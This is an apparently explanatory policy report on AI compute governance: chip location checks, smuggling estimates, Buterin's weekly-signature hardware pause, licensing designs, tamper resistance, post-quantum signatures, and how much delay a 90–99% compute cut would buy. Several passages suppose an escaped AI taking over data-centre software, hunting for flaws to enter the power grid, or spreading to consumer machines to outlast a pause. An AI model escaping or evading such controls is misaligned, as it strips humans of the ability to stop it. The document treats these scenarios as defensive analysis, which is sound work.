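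The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need about ten more staff to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. The office did not estimate the security mechanisms' cost to chip companies, because under American budget rules the conditions of an export licence do not count as a mandate.

### What the industry has said and done

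In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he privately discussed the technical questions with Nvidia staff, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account should be treated with some caution.

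Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks the location of its own AI chips in its data centres to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The industry's claim that the method is "untested" is stronger if it means that nobody has tried it on millions of chips in buildings whose owners want to cheat.

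Cost is a weak objection to pings. In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that they were the cheapest of the bill's main options. Infobae, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported this and added that they were also the hardest to evade. Pings are probably cheaper because a company pays for the software once, while inspectors have to visit every site repeatedly.

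Security is a more serious worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give attackers a new way into the chips and the systems that depend on them. The danger is smaller if the ping uses the identity check that modern chips already have, and the June text would bar Commerce from reading the bill as requiring new location hardware. A worldwide list of AI data centres would also be a valuable target for attackers, apart from the privacy objections to keeping one.

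Nvidia has built its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centres, and confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the tool so that the Commerce Department can audit their chips. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if each had the computing power of two and a half H100s, together they would equal only a little over 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

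### How much could stay hidden

A pause fails if too much hardware cannot be switched off. Let h be the share of the world's compute that nobody can switch off, and r the share of the rest that governments allow to run. The share still running is h + (1 − h) × r. Even if r is zero, a 90% cut is impossible once h is above 10%, and a 99% cut is impossible once h is above 1%.

Smuggling alone probably exceeds the smaller limit. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations already document close to the lower figure, so the true number is unlikely to be much smaller. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) covered 2024 alone and had a median of about 140,000 chips, but so little was known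 at the time that it ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Trade records provide a partial check on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with a large smuggling route, although countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

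Chinese-made chips are a separate gap, because they never pass through an American exporter. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of around 2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives estimates of 2.7 and 2.8 million from two analysts who used different methods. At least the first estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent from Western cloud providers, and a pause could reach those chips through the providers.

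The table compares these estimates with a world total of 20 million. The last column gives the share of all other chips that could keep running if governments wanted a 90% cut.

| Compute out of reach (H100-equivalents) | Share of world total | Deepest possible cut | Other chips that could run in a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low smuggling estimate) | 1.5% | 98.5% | 8.7% |
| 660,000 (median smuggling estimate) | 3.3% | 96.7% | 6.9% |
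| 1.6 million (high smuggling estimate) | 8% | 92% | 2.2% |
| 2 million (all of China's compute) | 10% | 90% | None |

A 99% cut would have failed in every row. A 90% cut would have worked if only the smuggled chips had escaped. If all of China had stayed out, everyone else would have had to switch off everything to reach 90%.

The smuggled chips are easier to find than the table suggests, because they are hidden mainly from the United States. The 660,000 H100-equivalents would need about 900 megawatts if they use as much power as H100s do. China's government could find much of that demand through its electricity companies, so the hidden share could fall substantially if China took part in a pause. Chips smuggled before 2026 are also a shrinking share of the world total. They would make up 1.3% of 50 million H100-equivalents, though smuggling has presumably continued.

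Undeclared sites could make up the difference. One percent of 20 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which would fit into 200 buildings with 1,000 chips each. Each building would use about 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory. In principle, a registry would show that the chips were missing, but only if someone had recorded them before they disappeared.

Exemptions also limit how far a pause could cut compute. If governments let anyone keep a cluster of up to 16 H100-equivalents running, 12,500 clusters of that size would use up all the compute left after a 99% cut, and 125,000 would use up what is left after a 90% cut. Epoch's totals leave out gaming cards, which Buterin would exempt. If gaming cards provided 2% of the world's AI compute, a 99% cut in the world total would be impossible even with a perfect registry.

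## Chips that stop without weekly signatures

Governments can use a registry to locate a chip, but its owner can still use it. A soft pause therefore needs either owners who obey an order to switch off or hardware that stops by itself, which Buterin preferred. In his scheme, every new data-centre AI chip would contain a small trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures from three international bodies each week. He described the scheme in two sentences and left most of the details to engineers.

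### The weekly check, step by step

The scheme relies on digital signatures. A signer creates two linked numbers, a private key that he keeps secret and a public key that he gives to everyone. He uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that message. The check fails if even one letter has changed.

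A working version might run like this:

1. Each body creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one secret. Manufacturers write the three public keys permanently into the trusted part of every chip.
2. Each week, all three bodies sign the same short message, such as "AI chips may run in week 312", and publish their signatures.
3. Each data centre downloads the message and the signatures and passes them to its chips.
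4. Each chip checks the three signatures against its public keys and checks that the message is for the current week.
5. If everything is correct, the chip runs until the week ends.
6. If a signature is missing or wrong, or the message is out of date, the chip stops doing AI calculations until it receives a valid message.

A single body can start a pause by withholding its signature, without sending the chips a command. An owner could block a "stop" command by unplugging a cable, but a chip that needs permission to continue will stop if it is disconnected. A smuggled chip in an unknown building would also stop, as long as it contains the trusted part. An AI that had taken over a data centre's software could not keep the chips running either, provided that no software can change the signature check.

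Chips keep running until the current week's signatures expire, so a pause takes effect up to seven days after the signing bodies decide on it, with an average delay of three and a half days. Daily signatures would reduce the average to 12 hours, but one missed day would then accidentally stop AI data centres around the world.

Buterin's version also has no setting between on and off. Every chip with the part would stop, so the 1–10% of compute left running would be consumer machines, older chips and chips from manufacturers that had not joined. The signing bodies could allow partial operation by adding a speed limit to the week number they sign, such as "5% of full speed in week 312". Chips already slow themselves to save power or avoid overheating, so such a limit looks feasible. A hospital could then keep its most important systems running, but an army would also keep 5% of its compute.

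### Why approving one chip approves them all

A chip's decision to keep running depends on the message, the signatures, its public keys and the date. The message names no chip, and all the chips have the same keys, so they all reach the same result. If the three bodies approve an army's data centre, a university can copy the same few kilobytes of data and keep its own chips running. Buterin called the signatures "device-independent" in this sense.

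The argument fails if some chips contain different keys. An army's supplier could install keys that the army controls, letting the army sign its own weekly messages. Inspectors would have to compare the keys in a sample of chips, which is easier because public keys are not secret.

It also fails if chips accept messages with conditions attached. The bodies could sign "all chips may run except numbers 1 to 100,000". Every chip would receive the same message, but only one owner's chips would stop. The trusted part of each chip should therefore accept only a week number and perhaps a speed limit.

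The bodies could still cheat by announcing a pause and secretly giving that week's signed message to one army, whose chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped. A leak would end the pause worldwide, but armies are used to guarding secrets.

Buterin's optional extra step addresses this problem by having each chip also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record copied across many computers. The bodies could then approve the army's chips only by publishing signatures that everyone else could use too.

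A chip cannot store a whole blockchain, so it would instead check a zero-knowledge proof that the network had accepted a block containing the three signatures. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Some of these proofs are very short, and a small processor can check them quickly. The secrecy hardly matters here, since the blockchain is public.

The chip must still distinguish the real blockchain from a private imitation. On Ethereum, people who have deposited money sign each block, and a block becomes final once those with two-thirds of the deposits have signed. An army faking a final block would need the signing keys for that share of the deposits. But the chip would have to keep up with changes to the list of signers and to Ethereum's rules for as long as it ran. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation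 wants to make its main network resistant to quantum computers and AI by mid-2028. If a manufacturer fixed today's rules into chips in 2027, the chips might be unable to check the blockchain a year later.

A simpler method would be a public log kept by several independent organisations, each of which signs every entry. Chrome and Safari already reject website certificates that lack evidence of publication in such logs. A log would give most of the same protection with ordinary signatures, but more organisations would have to keep their keys safe.

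### Licences that name one chip

Most earlier designs gave each chip its own permission. In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND described "offline licensing", in which a chip stops after a set amount of processing until its owner enters a new licence that works only on that chip. It is called offline because the owner can carry the licence to a machine that never connects to the internet. In the same month Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed a security module in a report for the Center for a New American Security. The module would block a chip that lacks up-to-date software or, where one is required, a valid licence.

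This research mainly concerned export controls, which have to treat owners differently. A government must be able to supply a Malaysian cloud company while refusing a smuggler's shell company next door.

Per-device licences are already common in business. When an iPhone installs new system software, Apple's servers sign the software for that particular phone. Intel has sold server processors with features that stay off until the customer buys a licence for that processor. Both systems work at scale, but few of those customers have much to gain from breaking them, while a laboratory racing to build superintelligence would have a great deal to gain.

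In 2025 Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. They would add a second processor that checks the AI chip's activity against a set of rules, and put both inside a protective enclosure. The chip might, for example, stop a training run that had used too much compute, or certify that a model had passed a safety test without revealing the model. The rules could change after the chip was sold, and two rival countries could agree that neither may change them alone.

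FlexHEG could include Buterin's weekly check as one of its rules. That flexibility is useful because nobody knows what the best rules for AI will be in 2032, but it also makes abuse easier. After an update, a processor that enforces a limit on everyone could enforce it on only one company. FlexHEG is also much more complicated, which leaves more room for mistakes.

Representative Bill Foster's plan is the closest to becoming law, although he has yet to publish a bill. The licensing bill he plans for next year would require each chip to verify its licence before connecting, Infobae reports. In 2025 he wanted chips not to start without the proper export licence, which Tom's Hardware considered much harder than locating a chip. An export licence belongs to a particular buyer, so such a check would almost certainly let officials approve some owners and refuse others. The American government could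 use it to pause AI by renewing no licences, but it could also exempt American companies whenever it liked.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its "Compute Pause Button". The button would stop only training runs above a certain size, and a panel of experts would revise the threshold as algorithms improved. Hospitals and offices could keep using existing models, while Buterin's switch would stop those models wherever they ran on chips with the trusted part. But somebody would have to be able to tell a large training run from thousands of small jobs, whereas Buterin's chips only have to read a date and check signatures.

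The table compares the four designs. The entries for Foster's proposal are inferences from his description.

| Design | What the chip needs | What the issuer learns about the owner | Who can be singled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-chip scheme | One public message for all chips | Nothing, since anyone can pass the message on | Nobody, if all chips have the same keys |
| Offline licensing | A licence for that chip | Which chip needs a licence, how often, and usually who owns it | Any chip or owner |
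| FlexHEG | Compliance with rules that can change | Whatever the rules require, which may be very little | Nobody, or any chip, owner or type of use, depending on the rules |
| Foster's proposal | A valid licence to operate | Probably the identity of the chip and its owner | Probably any licence holder |

Per-device licences would let a government disable stolen chips in ordinary times and spare hospitals during a pause. Buterin gave up both benefits because he expected that any power to make exceptions would eventually be used to exempt the military. Under a device-independent scheme, anyone who wants an exception has to build different chips years ahead, which gives inspectors time to notice. Whether the rigidity is worth it depends mainly on how much one trusts the issuer.

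Buterin also argued that people would find going online every week so annoying that there would be strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer hardware. This is one of his weaker points, because phones and laptops are online almost constantly and could receive such a small message alongside other updates without their owners noticing. A law limiting the scheme to data-centre chips would protect consumers better.

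### What current chips can already do

Much of the technology exists. Data-centre chips commonly check a signature on their firmware, the built-in software that starts them, and do not load it if the check fails. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, an open-source design for a security block that performs this check and can be built into data-centre chips. Hardware that can verify signed firmware can also verify a signed week number.

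Petrie argued in 2024 that offline licensing might not require new chips. From public documents, he inferred that Nvidia's H100 probably already had the three features a basic version needs: signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. He thought a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips with these features within a year. Buterin's scheme needs the same features and is simpler to run, because nobody has to issue millions of separate licences.

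A firmware check would probably not last long if owners wanted to remove it. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a gaming card that detected cryptocurrency mining and ran it at about half speed. A month later Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 miners had software that defeated it on most of the affected cards. Recognising mining is harder than checking a signature, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Buterin's proposal. Still, the limit lasted little more than a year, even though miners stood to gain only a modest amount of money by removing it.

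For stronger protection, designers would wire the check directly to the circuits that do AI calculations, so that firmware could not skip it. They would also need to add a trustworthy clock and protect the part against physical interference. These changes require a new AI chip, which usually takes two to three years to go from design to mass production. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that change the hardware.

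Nvidia opposes such features. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote in August 2025 that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. His objection is strongest against designs with a backdoor, or with an issuer that can disable a single customer. Buterin's design has neither, and the code for checking a signature can be public. But a fault in the trusted component could stop a working data centre, and an attacker who prevented one signatory from signing would stop every data centre that depends on the signatures.

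Regular drills would expose some of these faults. The signing bodies could let authorization lapse for an hour between two weekly signatures and see whether the world's chips stopped and restarted properly. Drills would do little to catch cheats, who could switch off their altered chips by hand for the hour.

### How a chip knows what week it is

The trusted part must reject old messages, or an owner could keep replaying last month's. The obvious method is for the chip to store the highest week number it has accepted and accept only higher ones. This needs no clock beyond a timer that counts seven days of operation, but it has a serious flaw.

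A chip that last accepted the message for week 200 and then sat in a warehouse until a pause began after week 312 could still run for 112 weeks, longer than the two-year pause. Its owner could give it the published message for week 201, run it for seven days, then give it the message for week 202, and so on. An ordinary company would lose a lot of money by leaving chips idle for two years, since newer ones would overtake them, but an army preparing for a pause might accept that loss. Even new chips that had spent two months in transit could run for an extra two months, unless the seller updated them on delivery.

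A clock that keeps running when the power is off would solve this, because the chip could then reject the message for week 201 as out of date. But the clock would need a battery, which would eventually run down, and owners could try to slow or stop the clock. If it failed, the chip would have to get the date from an outside source and be able to reject a recording of an old message.

The usual solution is to reverse the random-number test used in location checks, so that the chip sends the number and a time server signs it together with the current date. The bodies that sign the weekly message cannot do this themselves, because they would have to answer each chip separately and could then refuse some of them. A time server creates less of this danger because it sees only a random number, which need not reveal whose chip sent it, and signing the correct date doesn't authorise anything. However,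 a dishonest time server could let chips reuse old messages by signing false dates, so chips should require answers from several servers.

### Protecting the chip from its owner

Unlike most computer security, which keeps strangers out, a pause has to work against the chip's owner, who has the chip in hand, can take as long as he likes and can practise on spares.

An important advantage of Buterin's scheme is that the trusted part contains only public keys, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them. He has to change the keys or disconnect the check, and repeat the work on every chip. Per-device licensing and FlexHEG usually require a secret key inside each chip to prove the chip's identity or sign statements about its work, and a thief who extracts that key can impersonate the chip.

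In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company announced that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the security features of current Intel and AMD server processors. The manufacturers do not promise to protect these features against physical attacks. A chip used to enforce a pause would need stronger protection, closer to that of the sealed modules in which banks keep their keys. Some of these modules erase the keys when someone opens them.

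Whether the protection is enough depends on how much it would cost to defeat it across a whole cluster. Suppose an owner has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If altering a chip costs $5,000 and ruins one in ten, the owner spends $50 million on alterations and loses $30 million of chips. This adds about 27% to the cost of the cluster. That would deter a university, but not a government that thought it was in a race.

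The time needed to alter chips may be a better defence than the cost. If a skilled team can alter 20 chips a day, 10,000 chips take 500 days, which is most of a two-year pause. This works only if the owner starts after the pause begins. Random inspections would have to find any chips altered earlier, which would be easier if tampering left a visible mark. Manufacturers can therefore help a good deal by making tampering slow and visible, even if they cannot make an unbreakable chip.

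### Signatures that must stay safe for a decade

Anyone could read the public keys stored in millions of chips, so the signatures would have to remain unforgeable for as long as any of those chips was in use. Most chips today check their firmware with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. A large quantum computer could work out the private keys for both, which would let its owner sign the weekly message. Nobody has such a machine yet, but a chip designed in 2027 could still be running in 2037.

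Cryptographers have developed replacements for this reason. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved a signature method called ML-DSA, which depends on hard problems about lattices, or grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices that drew on work by unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum method that solves some of the underlying problems much faster than earlier ones, but only at enormous sizes.

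The result doesn't break the standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest version. The attack gains its advantage as each component grows, but the standards become stronger by adding more components of a fixed size. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon and cannot say whether it will then work against the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes. He also says some systems have begun using it to sign software. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards but wanted cryptographers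 to re-examine their projections because AI is improving quickly as an analytical tool.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices then issued a broader warning on 2 December, saying AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and they did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). Matishak and Martin (2026, *Feds*) found it unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's work, since the NSA mentioned several companies. The vagueness caused some alarm, but experts told Geller (2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

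The NSA warned that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that its other security checks depend on, and the trusted part of the chip in Buterin's scheme would be one. If its algorithm were broken, governments might have to replace the chips.

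Official deadlines help a little. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Chipmakers that want those customers will have to build in suitable signature checks anyway. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, civilian agencies must move their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035. AI chips sold with older signatures in the next few years could still be running at both dates.

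A hash-based signature is probably the safest choice for the weekly message. It depends on little more than a hash function, which turns any message into a short fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. It therefore avoids the lattice problems that Anthropic studied. The NSA's list of approved algorithms, as Stern (2026) presented it in March, includes two hash-based methods, LMS and XMSS, specifically for signing software and firmware.

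A signer using LMS, a hash-based signature scheme, prepares a fixed number of one-time keys and must never use one twice, because reuse can allow forgery. This is awkward for a busy website but hardly matters for a body that signs one message a week. It could use key 312 in week 312, and 1,024 keys would last almost 20 years. Each signature takes up only a few kilobytes.

Requiring three signatures gives less protection when only one body refuses to sign. A forger must fake all three signatures if every body refuses, but only the missing one if the other two still sign. The chips are then only as secure as that body's algorithm. Each body should therefore sign with two methods that have different mathematical foundations, and the chip should check both. This follows CIRG's general advice to combine such schemes.

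The cryptographers and the NSA also want systems whose algorithms are easy to replace. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the agency's requirements include enough processing power and memory for future algorithms. Easy replacement conflicts with Buterin's aim, because anyone who can replace the software in the trusted part can also replace the rule. An update meant to repair the signature check could also add a list of chips to switch off. Designers could reduce the danger by letting updates change only the keys and algorithms, and by requiring all three bodies to sign the same public update for every chip. They could also install spare keys for a second algorithm at the factory.

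This matters more for a pause than for most uses of cryptography, because the bodies would withhold their signatures only when AI had become dangerously capable, and AI systems are already finding new attacks on cryptography. Anyone trying to break the pause might be able to use an AI that is better at cryptanalysis than anyone before it. The Block reports that Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher, told people not to rely on the impractical size of Anthropic's attack, because such obstacles have tended to disappear. He thought the papers supported Ethereum's cautious plan to use only hash-based signatures. The Block also quotes Buterin, who said that the attack did not affect some alternatives but that "we desperately need" new foundations for systems that compute on encrypted data. The weekly check does not compute on encrypted data, so it can do without the methods that worried him.

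### How long until enough chips carry the part

Chips sold before the part exists would keep running through a pause. If the world's total compute grows by a factor of g each year and every new chip carries the part, older chips make up 1/gᵗ of the total after t years. At Epoch AI's latest growth rate of 2.5 times a year, a pause could cut compute by 90% after about two and a half years and by 99% after about five. A registry that covers only new chips would take just as long.

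The table varies the assumptions. The faster rate is a doubling every seven months, which Epoch AI estimated earlier in 2026. The slower rate might follow if investment in data centres dropped sharply.

| Assumption | Years until a 90% cut is possible | Years until a 99% cut is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 2.5 times a year | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Growth of 3.3 times a year | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Growth of 1.5 times a year | 5.7 | 11.4 |
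| 2.5 times a year, but 5% of new compute lacks the part | 3.2 | Never |
| 2.5 times a year, and 71% of existing compute gets a firmware check | 1.2 | 3.7 |

A slowdown in building data centres would therefore delay the switch, because old chips would make up a larger share of the total for longer. This gives Buterin a practical reason to prefer a pause button to a moratorium on construction. The switch would also be ready soonest if AI grew fastest, which is when he would most want it.

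The figures for 5% of new compute matter because some manufacturers may refuse to join. If Chinese chipmakers stayed out and supplied 10% of new compute, even a 90% cut would never be possible. Smuggling would matter much less than it does for a registry, since a smuggled chip with the part would also stop without the weekly signatures.

Designing the chips would add to the delay. If engineers start at the beginning of 2027 and the first chips with the part go on sale two years later, growth of 2.5 times a year would make a 90% cut possible by the middle of 2031 and a 99% cut possible at the beginning of 2034. If work had started when Buterin made his proposal in January 2025, the dates would have been mid-2029 and the beginning of 2032. His scenario put dangerous AI about five years away, in 2030, so an immediate start would have allowed a 90% cut about six months before then and a 99% cut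 two years after.

The last row of the table suggests a faster start. The five technology companies that held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 could install a firmware version of the check on chips that support it while engineers design the stronger hardware version. Some of their chips may lack the necessary features, so this would cover at most 71% of the world's AI compute. Firmware is easier to defeat than hardware, but these companies run large, well-known sites that inspectors can visit. Governments would then have a weak off switch for most of the world's AI compute within a year or two, and could replace it with a stronger one as the old chips wore out.

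## How much time a 90–99% cut in compute would buy

Once enough chips depend on weekly signatures, withholding the signatures would slow AI development for a year or two. How much it slows depends on what drives AI progress besides the number of chips. Buterin also made the bolder claim that reducing compute 10 to 100 times "can easily make the difference" between a runaway superintelligence winning or losing a fast battle against the people trying to stop it. A cut could work well for slowing research but badly for weakening an AI that already exists, or the reverse.

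### Years of growth undone

The easiest way to measure a cut is by how long companies took to build up the compute it removes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that the leading laboratories may be able to increase their training compute fivefold a year for another year or two. At that rate, a 90% (10-fold) cut undoes log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years of growth, and a 99% (100-fold) cut undoes about 2.9 years. The world's total stock of AI chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year, so the same cuts to that stock undo about 2.5 and 5 years of growth.

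These periods are short because each step up in AI capability multiplies the compute required. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes the same point about American laboratories and concludes that one that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect.

Better algorithms make up for some of the lost compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year, a laboratory with a tenth of its chips can match the result of its best earlier training run after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). If it falls sixfold each year, this takes about 1.3 years.

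Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, but their data allowed anything from five to 14 months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 5.3 and 1.8 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 3.5 times a year. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families to measure how the length of task a model can complete rises with its training compute, then uses this relationship to estimate how much algorithms have contributed. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post that uses a model from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, assumes that software efficiency now improves perhaps tenfold a year.

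| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time to offset a 90% cut | Time to offset a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.5 times | 1.8 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

A pause can cause a long delay even if better algorithms soon offset the cut in compute, because the laboratories would otherwise have moved far ahead. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold. After two years without a pause, the laboratories could train with the equivalent of 900 times their starting compute. After two years with a tenth of their starting chips, they could train with the equivalent of 3.6 times their starting compute, a level they would otherwise have reached in four or five months. The pause would therefore have delayed them by about 19 months. If algorithms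 improved only threefold a year, the laboratories would still be slightly below their starting point after two years, and the pause would have delayed them by the full two years.

### Whether algorithms improve without big experiments

Those calculations assume that researchers would find better algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips. They may not, because testing ideas takes compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, this depends on whether improvements that work on small models also work on large ones. If the benefits of the most important improvements appear only at a large scale, a pause would slow research as well as training, and the times in the table would be too short.

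The opposite worry is that software could improve explosively on the chips that already exist. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that factories would not limit this progress. Soon after AI can do all AI research, companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. But these AI researchers need chips to run, so a 90% cut in compute would remove nine out of ten of them.

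The evidence is mixed. In the theory behind *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth in compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A comparison of Llama and Qwen models fits the theory, but it shows only that more compute makes a better model, not that researchers need more compute to discover better methods.

Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR's November report, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, found that AI progress sped up in late 2025 without faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because the report relies on private data and Anthropic's own measure of capability. It also does not cover what would have happened if Anthropic had lost most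 of its chips.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers a company that loses 90% of the chips it uses for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training its best models. Progress at first slows tenfold, because the company can do only a tenth as much training each month. Its algorithms keep improving, though more slowly, and each improvement gets more out of the remaining chips, so progress partly recovers.

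Let r be the factor by which the cut slows algorithmic research, and let β measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The company's progress eventually settles at a slowdown of

N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1+β)).

N equals r if ideas get no harder to find (β = 0), and approaches ten if they get harder very quickly. With r = 4 and β = 1, for example, N is about 6.3. The post's median estimate is a sixfold slowdown, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 3.5 and 8.

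With a sixfold slowdown, a one-year pause would allow two months' worth of progress and buy ten months. A 3.5-fold slowdown would buy about eight and a half months, and an eightfold slowdown about ten and a half. A short pause might do a little better, because progress starts at a tenth of its old speed and takes time to recover. These figures are relative to a company whose compute has stopped growing, so the gain over a company that is still expanding would be larger.

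The estimate rests on weak evidence, though. It is sensitive to the current speed of software progress, which nobody has measured well, and to how much research depends on experiments, which the AI Futures Project estimated by polling AI researchers. The model also treats AI development as one continuous training run. Companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which would take much longer with a tenth of the chips, so the actual slowdown could be greater.

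### What finished models could still do

During a pause, a company would keep its best model's trained parameters, and could run the model on whatever chips remained or improve it with a little more training. On the first day of the pause, the most capable AI in the world would be as capable as it was the day before, but fewer copies of it could run. A company that could run a million copies beforehand could run 100,000 after a 90% cut and 10,000 after a 99% cut.

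Buterin's claim about a battle depends on how much those missing copies matter. Suppose an escaped AI needs to search a large amount of software for a flaw that would let it into the power grid, and the search would take ten days with all its chips. With a tenth of them it would take 100 days, and with a hundredth it would take nearly three years. Defenders could use that time to find the flaw first or track the AI down. A 10-fold to 100-fold cut could easily be decisive against an AI that wins by searching.

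The cut would help much less if the AI needed only a few copies, perhaps to persuade one laboratory worker to make a virus. It would also weaken the defenders. Hugging Face relied on an AI model to analyse the July attack, and during a pause its security team would have to do the same work with a tenth of the compute or less. People would still have an advantage in tasks that need no AI chips, such as disconnecting networks, restoring backups and sending the police to a building. But the weekly signatures could take up to seven days to expire, and an AI that had spread to consumer machines could keep running there.

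Timing affects both purposes of the cut. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) argues that a delay is worth most late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI systems are clever enough to help with safety research. It criticises permanent limits on research compute because most of the delay they cause comes earlier. This favours Buterin's idea of waiting for a critical moment, but his pause would also switch off most of the AI systems that could help with safety.

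A late cut may also buy less time. A commenter on the LessWrong post modelled strikes on AI compute using the AI Futures Project's estimates of software progress. In this model, cutting the leading laboratory's compute by 90% and attacking the AI supply chain delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, but the delay shrank to six months when the strike came shortly before the final training run would have finished. The comment is unreviewed, and a soft pause would leave chip factories alone, but the pattern makes sense because cutting compute can't prevent the training of a model that already exists.

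In his Hinton Lectures in November 2026, Christiano argued that AI companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down properly when it matters. A soft pause would need similar preparation, and equipping the chips would take years.

### Buterin's case for building more slowly

Many voters blame data centres for higher electricity bills and strained water supplies, according to The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun*. In an X post on 8 November 2026, Buterin defended the movement to limit them. According to Frances, he argued that because algorithms are improving, today's data centres will do in four years, "probably sooner", what bigger ones could do in two. He thought the world could use the extra time to protect itself against cyberattacks and biological threats. He also expected that slowing AI by a year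 would delay science by "much less than one year", since many things besides AI hold research back.

Buterin's figures are exactly right only if algorithms improve as fast as data centres grow. Suppose algorithms improve by a factor a each year and data centres grow by a factor k. After two years, the bigger data centres can do a² × k² times as much as today's do now. After four years, today's data centres can do a⁴ times as much. The two are equal only if a = k. With threefold algorithmic progress and compute growing 2.5 times a year, today's data centres would need about 3.7 years to match what the bigger ones could do after two, close to his four. If compute for the largest training runs kept growing five times a year, they would need 4.9.

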